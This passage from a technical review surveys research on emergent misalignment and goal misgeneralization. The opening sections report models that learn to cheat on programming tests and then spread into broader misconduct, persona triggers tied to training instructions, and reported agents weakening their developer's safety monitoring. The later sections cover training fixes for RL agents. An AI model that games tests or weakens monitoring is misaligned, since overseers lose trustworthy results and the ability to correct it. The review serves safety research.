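MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The remedy may not always work, since Golechha and colleagues (2026) attempted a replication and found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

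The usual explanation is that permission changes what the cheating is evidence of. Suppose a model starts out giving a 1% probability to the assistant in its training data being malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a security hole into someone's code half the time, and a well-meaning one would do so once in a thousand times. These numbers are invented, but they show how much one sample can matter. After a single piece of insecure code, the probability of malice is

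0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant will probably supply it. With a chance of 90% for each, the probability of malice stays at

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 1%.

Training has an effect similar to this calculation, although the network doesn't literally do it. Training changes the model in whatever way makes the sample answers more likely. If the prompt already makes insecure code likely, training has less to change and is less likely to alter how the model behaves in general. Nadaf measured this in the first step of fine-tuning. A sentence that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the push towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, while a scrambled text of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not check whether the benefit lasted to the end of training.

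The drawback is that the model may learn to connect the behaviour with the permission. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment, adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without this instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time when tested with it, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led the models to claim to be Hitler. The effects varied widely between random seeds, and another inoculating instruction worked much better.

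Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success. One is that in reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, which already fit the permission in the prompt. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on wrong answers written by another model.

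Training on written-out reasoning also lowered the rate. In a similar experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 6.3% after training on answers alone and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. The reasoning typically repeats the harmless explanation that the user wants a wrong answer. Finally, cheating on a programming test may be less closely tied to malice than Hitler's biography is, so the permission would have less to undo.

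Jose and Stastny tried to give the model permission to reward hack in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view under pressure. But when it learned to cheat, its misconduct spread even further than in cheating models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

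The result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and more of this training might work better. But it shows that what a model says about a behaviour does not reliably predict what it will learn from practising it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing connection between reward hacking and misconduct.

A model may also infer permission that nobody meant to give. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

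### A broad character or a simple feature

The calculation with malicious and well-meaning assistants assumes that the model infers a character from its training data and then acts as that character everywhere. Training may instead strengthen a simple feature that helps with the narrow task and happens to affect many other answers. A model could learn something like "give the harmful answer" without inferring a character who would give it. This would resemble the simplicity bias of image classifiers. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task.

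The control with insecure code for teaching supports the explanation that the model infers a character, because the code is the same and only the apparent intention differs. The Hitler data support this explanation even more clearly. A taste for Wagner is not harmful, so the rule "give the harmful answer" would not help a model reproduce the 90 samples, but knowing whose biography they match would.

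Nadaf looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar for medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking these directions:

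| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the reckless-speaker directions blocked | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions blocked | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the reckless-speaker directions added | Up to 45.4% |

This is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning makes use of a character the model already had, because the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice itself and so had no narrow lesson to spread. Removing the directions after fine-tuning, when the model had already learned to give bad advice, eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The original control result also did not replicate in Nadaf's model. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions with a teaching purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

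Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a general change of character should show up everywhere, while emergent misalignment fades with distance from the training data. They took 822 questions from real conversations and used the original model's activations to measure how close each was to the fine-tuning data. In 12 combinations of models and data, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer questions. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

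The correlation of −0.73 makes the relationship look tighter than it is. It is based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and Li and colleagues report it for the layer of each network where it was strongest. In three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The pattern also appeared in the fourth dataset, insecure code, which did not have this problem.

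Their experiments on format are more convincing because they changed the training data directly. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content. Such changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A malicious character should be about as easy to infer from bad advice in either format, unless the model also links the character to the format.

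Li and colleagues also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different models. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, its share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. If both kinds of training had produced the same misaligned character, removing either direction should have reduced the misaligned answers.

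Other work also counts against the idea that a single villainous character explains these failures. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets, and finds that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show that widely used models learn accidental links between format and behaviour because developers assemble the training data from separate collections with their own styles. For example, a model may reject a true statement when the question has a certain form, an error that can be explained without any change of character.

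The evidence best fits a mixture of simple triggers and learned characters. Simple features such as a Python template or a mention of fish often trigger a model's misbehavior, but the misbehavior is too varied to come from a simple rule about code or recipes, and looks more like the conduct of a certain kind of person. If so, Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single character that is active everywhere, but not against characters that depend on the context.

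Nadaf used supervised fine-tuning, as did Li and colleagues, so their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The most relevant evidence on reinforcement learning comes from another experiment by Jose and Stastny. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning had taught this model to cheat on programming tests, it appealed to consequences much more often when justifying its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat without them had this effect. Programming tests and moral dilemmas have little in common on the surface, so the model probably connected them through the documents' description of reward hackers.

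## Methods for keeping a category within its intended scope

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels did much to correct the CoinRun agent's behavior, but a designer would only do this if they suspected that the coin's position mattered. Some methods therefore search automatically for situations that reveal what the agent has learned, or keep several interpretations of the training data until a person can choose between them. Others use advice from a language model or let the agent ask for help when something looks unfamiliar.

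### Training on the worst levels

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, so failing in rare levels costs an agent very little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ).

A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and training then reduces that regret. Researchers call this objective minimax regret.

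If a mouse fails in only 100 of 10,000 mazes, such an adversary would repeatedly place it in those 100, where it earns almost none of the available reward.

By Theorem 2, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value has an average return in deployment within ε of the best possible, however common distinguishing levels are there. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable value is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and at most ε on average over any mix of levels. With ε = 0.02, the mouse could lose no more than 0.02 in deployment, whereas Theorem 1 allowed ordinary training to return a mouse that loses more than 0.72. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mix must be within ε of minimax regret.

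The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can produce. If the adversary can move the cheese but never change its colour, the theorem doesn't cover how the mouse will respond to blue cheese. The reward must also be correct in unusual levels, so someone must already have decided whether a red line counts. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant, since no policy can avoid regret in a maze where the agent's observations don't show the line.

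When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return, the method failed badly. In one of their mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of ordinary training levels, but these unsolvable levels typically made up around 80% of the adversary's selection. The agents did poorly even in ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in a maze that nobody could solve.

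### Regret-based training in three grid-worlds

The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the distinguishing levels separated the cheese from the dish. The third game, a version of Keys and Chests, had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels.

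Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two adversaries. The simpler one keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. The more advanced one also makes altered copies of these levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, its alterations could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could only use them to make more distinguishing levels from those it had already found.

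Both adversaries need a value for the best possible return in a level. In practice, the researchers estimated it with the highest return the agent had achieved there, but they also tried exact values, which they calculated by solving each maze.

In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, while 1% was enough for every regret-based method. The advanced adversary with exact values was robust in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

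Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute. In the dish game, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, agents gradually stopped following the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them to the level that most regret-based methods reached within 200 million. (Regret-based training took about twice as long per run, 80 minutes instead of 40.)

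The dish game also shows how regret-based training can counteract an inductive bias. The dish appeared in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, which made the dish the more available feature. Adding dish channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that followed the dish, but made little difference to the regret-based methods.

### When the adversary misses the problem

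An adversary that can only make existing distinguishing levels more common cannot help if training contains none. The advanced adversary succeeded without any such levels when its alterations could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. But a designer who builds in those alterations has already guessed which features might matter.

A different failure occurred in Keys and Chests, where the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used practical estimates of regret. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, because chests are rare there and it spends its time on keys. If it still opens one, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary then discards the level that would have corrected the agent. This weakness is serious because exact regret values are available only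 in games simple enough to solve by other means.

When the researchers kept the walls fixed and moved the cheese from square to square, they found that some otherwise successful mouse agents did badly when the cheese was in certain positions.

### Several rules and one question

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the new situations, but sometimes a designer has only unlabelled examples of them, such as photographs from a hospital where the classifier will be used. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method for this case, DivDis, which trains a network with several output parts, or heads. The heads share image-processing layers, but each gives its own answer.

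Training requires every head to label the training pictures correctly and makes the heads' answers to the unlabelled pictures as statistically independent as possible. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled pictures may be using the same feature in reverse.

Suppose all the cows in training stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One head may learn to sort by animal and another by background. The program then picks the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, for a person to label. The head with the most correct answers becomes the classifier. A person can also choose between the heads without new labels by looking at maps of the image regions each one relies on, although such maps misled researchers about the Pong agents.

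In one test, every waterbird in training appeared against water and every landbird against land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background:

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two models trained independently | 34.8% |
| The same two, with labels used to choose the better one | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Independently trained models tend to learn the same shortcut, so choosing between them hardly helps. With only four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128 for further training. It recognised tumours at an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. But on photographs of celebrities, when developers had labels for the rare groups and could use them to tune both methods, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group and a rival method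 scored 81.1%.

### Which unlabelled examples help

DivDis needs few labels, but it also depends on having the right unlabelled pictures. Suppose these pictures show yellow lines, yellow gems, red lines and red gems equally often. A colour rule and a shape rule agree on the yellow line and the red gem and disagree on the other two objects. They agree on half the pictures, as independent rules would, so DivDis can find both.

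If the pictures contain only yellow gems and red lines, the two rules never agree. DivDis optimises for independence between the rules it learns, so it tends to learn something between colour and shape. Another method, D-BAT, optimises for complete disagreement and does best in this case, but it does worse on the balanced mixture.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved this for a simple two-dimensional problem and confirmed it on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled pictures did not suit the method. If those pictures still contained the old correlation, neither method could do better than chance. Switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two rules brought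 no meaningful improvement. These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone would always choose the best rule.

A more recent method describes the candidate features in words. *S²COPE* (2026) applies it to skin photographs in which coloured patches tend to accompany harmless lesions. Without any information about the patches, the system produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker". The researchers then used labels for the patches to decide which descriptions to filter out, and retrained the last part of the classifier.

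The filtering was tested by pasting a patch into each picture of a malignant lesion that the classifier had recognised. The patch made the classifier wrong 74.9% of the time before the filtering and 59.9% afterwards. The shortcut was much easier to identify than to remove, perhaps partly because the filter missed about one in six of the pictures with patches.

### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

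Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for safely extending a learned concept to situations where features that occurred together in training no longer do. Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by running right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and picked the function for reaching the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using that function as its reward.

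This agent collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. It also turned back for coins it had passed. Another version, which had no human answer, pursued the average of the two candidates and collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. This hedging helps only if an agent can serve both goals, which a mouse can't do when it has to choose between a gem and a line.

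The result is encouraging but hard to build on. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and Armstrong and colleagues do not separate levels where it died from levels where it ignored the coin. Because the algorithm is secret, outsiders can't repeat the experiment or find out which step produced the result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could scale to a full solution, but their evidence comes from this one game.

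The person supplied only one bit by choosing between two images. This was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two, and one of them was right. Deciding among all the categories that fit training on one of Brown and Young's 24 objects would take up to 23 yes-or-no answers, one for each remaining object. The person must also have an answer, and a designer asked about a row of small gems may not have one.

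### Guidance in words

A designer might tell the agent what to pursue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 master's thesis in which Giulio Starace investigated whether natural-language task descriptions could steer an agent's inductive bias towards the intended goal.

Stating the goal in words can keep a category within its intended scope only if the words add information that the training levels lack. If a mouse reads "go to the line" in every maze and always finds a yellow line, it can earn full reward without using the sentence. If it learns what "line" means from those same mazes, the word is as ambiguous as the reward, like "dax" for the agents of Hill and colleagues. The mouse would have to learn the word elsewhere, from mazes with red lines or from a language model trained on text that uses the word in many contexts.

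Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to critique an agent's behaviour. They trained the agent, a simulated mouse, in mazes where the cheese was in or near the top right corner, and paused two thirds of the way through its 75 million training steps. They then gave 300 of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo, with the mazes written out as text, and asked how the training might lead the mouse to the wrong goal. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 Turbo's responses identified that the cheese and its location could not be told apart in training.

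It also suggested varying the position of the cheese. The researchers ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but did not train it in them, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They asked about each pair in both orders because GPT-4 chose the second run more often than the first (56% against 43%). They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used its scores in place of the original reward for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes.

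The mouse found cheese in unfamiliar places more often for seven of the ten sizes of the region where training had placed the cheese. The gain was largest for size 4. There was no gain for size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner itself. This makes sense because the final stage of training used the original mazes, so the mouse never saw the cheese away from the corner, and a reward model that could distinguish the two was of little use.

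GPT-4 found the problem partly because the prompt mentioned that the goal had to generalise. The method also requires mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and a designer who has those could usually train in them. Nait El Barj and Sautory intend it for cases where the true reward is unavailable in the new mazes or the training environment can't be changed. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and may well find subtler ambiguities, but a better model wouldn't remove the obstacle at size 1.

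### Asking for help

If developers can't produce distinguishing situations before deployment, the agent has to handle them as they arise. Conservative Q-learning makes an agent avoid actions that its training data doesn't support. Another option is for the agent to hand the decision to an expert. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The expert was a second agent that had trained with moved coins, and it chose the ordinary agent's next move whenever that agent asked for help.

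The researchers tried five ways of measuring how unsure the agent was about its next action. In one, the agent asked for help whenever its most likely action had a low probability. The researchers also used an anomaly detector, which fits the smallest sphere around familiar observations and treats anything far from the centre as strange. One version of the detector used the image and another used the agent's internal features. They ran each method on 1,000 levels with several thresholds so that they could compare methods that asked equally often.

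Agents did better with any of the methods than with no help. Those that asked for help at random times did clearly better than those that asked when they were unsure, and about as well as those with an anomaly detector. The agents that asked when unsure did so most often at the right-hand wall, after they had already run past the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough to be useful.

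To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on levels with moved coins to decide when the expert should take over. A fair test would exclude such levels from training, so the results are an upper limit. Both helpers far outperformed the other methods and even the expert playing alone. The helper given the image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when the coin was out of view. The helper given only the ordinary agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

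Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on their critic. But the helper's behaviour is indirect evidence, because asking at ledges worked so well that a helper might not have used the coin even if the features had contained it. Training a simple readout to detect the coin from those features would be a more direct test.

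If Trinh and colleagues are right, an agent's uncertainty is least useful in the most important cases, because the agent can't be unsure about an object that its network has learned to discard. Uncertainty might work better for the maze mouse trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 squares, since its network had channels that tracked the cheese.

The experiment also leaves out the burden on the person being asked for help. Someone who had to take over for single steps at random points in a level would soon find it unbearable.

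### New combinations of familiar features

A coin in the middle of a level is hard to detect as unfamiliar because the agent has seen coins, ledges and the middles of levels many times, and only the coin's position is new. The coin also covers very few pixels, which Trinh and colleagues suggest is one reason the image-based detector did little better than the agent's own uncertainty.

Suppose half the photographs in a training set show wolves in snow and the other half show huskies on grass. A detector that evaluates the animal and the background separately gives a husky in snow a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as a wolf in snow. In fact, none of the photographs show a husky in snow, and 50% show a wolf in snow. Only a detector that evaluates both features together can detect this difference.

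A detector that instead flagged every new combination of features would stop the agent constantly, mostly for harmless reasons, such as a familiar monster in front of a familiar background that it had not appeared with in training. Twenty features with two possible values each can form more than a million combinations, and a training set of 100,000 pictures can contain less than a tenth of them. To flag only the combinations that matter, the detector would need to know which features define the intended category, which the training data does not determine.

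Disagreement between heads can also warn that an input is unfamiliar. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a network for satellite and aerial images whose heads learn to label clear pictures correctly and to disagree about blurred ones. Each training picture has a 30% chance of being blurred. Unlike DivDis, this method doesn't need unlabelled examples from the new setting. But blurring a picture doesn't change the combination of things in it, so there is little reason to expect these heads to disagree about a sharp photograph of a husky in the snow.

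### Rejecting targets that can't be reached

Some agents plan by generating a target situation and then working towards it. The model that proposes these targets is learned, so it can propose impossible ones. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) leaves the rest of the agent unchanged and adds an evaluator that estimates whether the agent can reach each proposed target and rejects those it judges unreachable.

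The evaluator learns from the agent's experience which targets are reachable. Any situation the agent reaches during an episode was reachable from the earlier ones, so the training procedure can relabel it as a target. These examples include no impossible targets, so the evaluator also trains on targets proposed by the agent's own model, which may be impossible. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes targets that are permanently out of reach from those that are only temporarily so. In controlled experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the evaluator significantly reduced the pursuit of impossible targets and improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

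In Keys and Chests, an agent tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. That agent did not plan by proposing places to go, but a planning agent with the same fault would keep proposing a place it could never reach. An evaluator that learns from experience which targets are reachable might prevent this, because the agent's failures would provide plenty of evidence. The evaluator would not stop the agent from collecting spare keys elsewhere in the maze, or a mouse from running to an empty corner when the cheese is somewhere else, because those targets are reachable.
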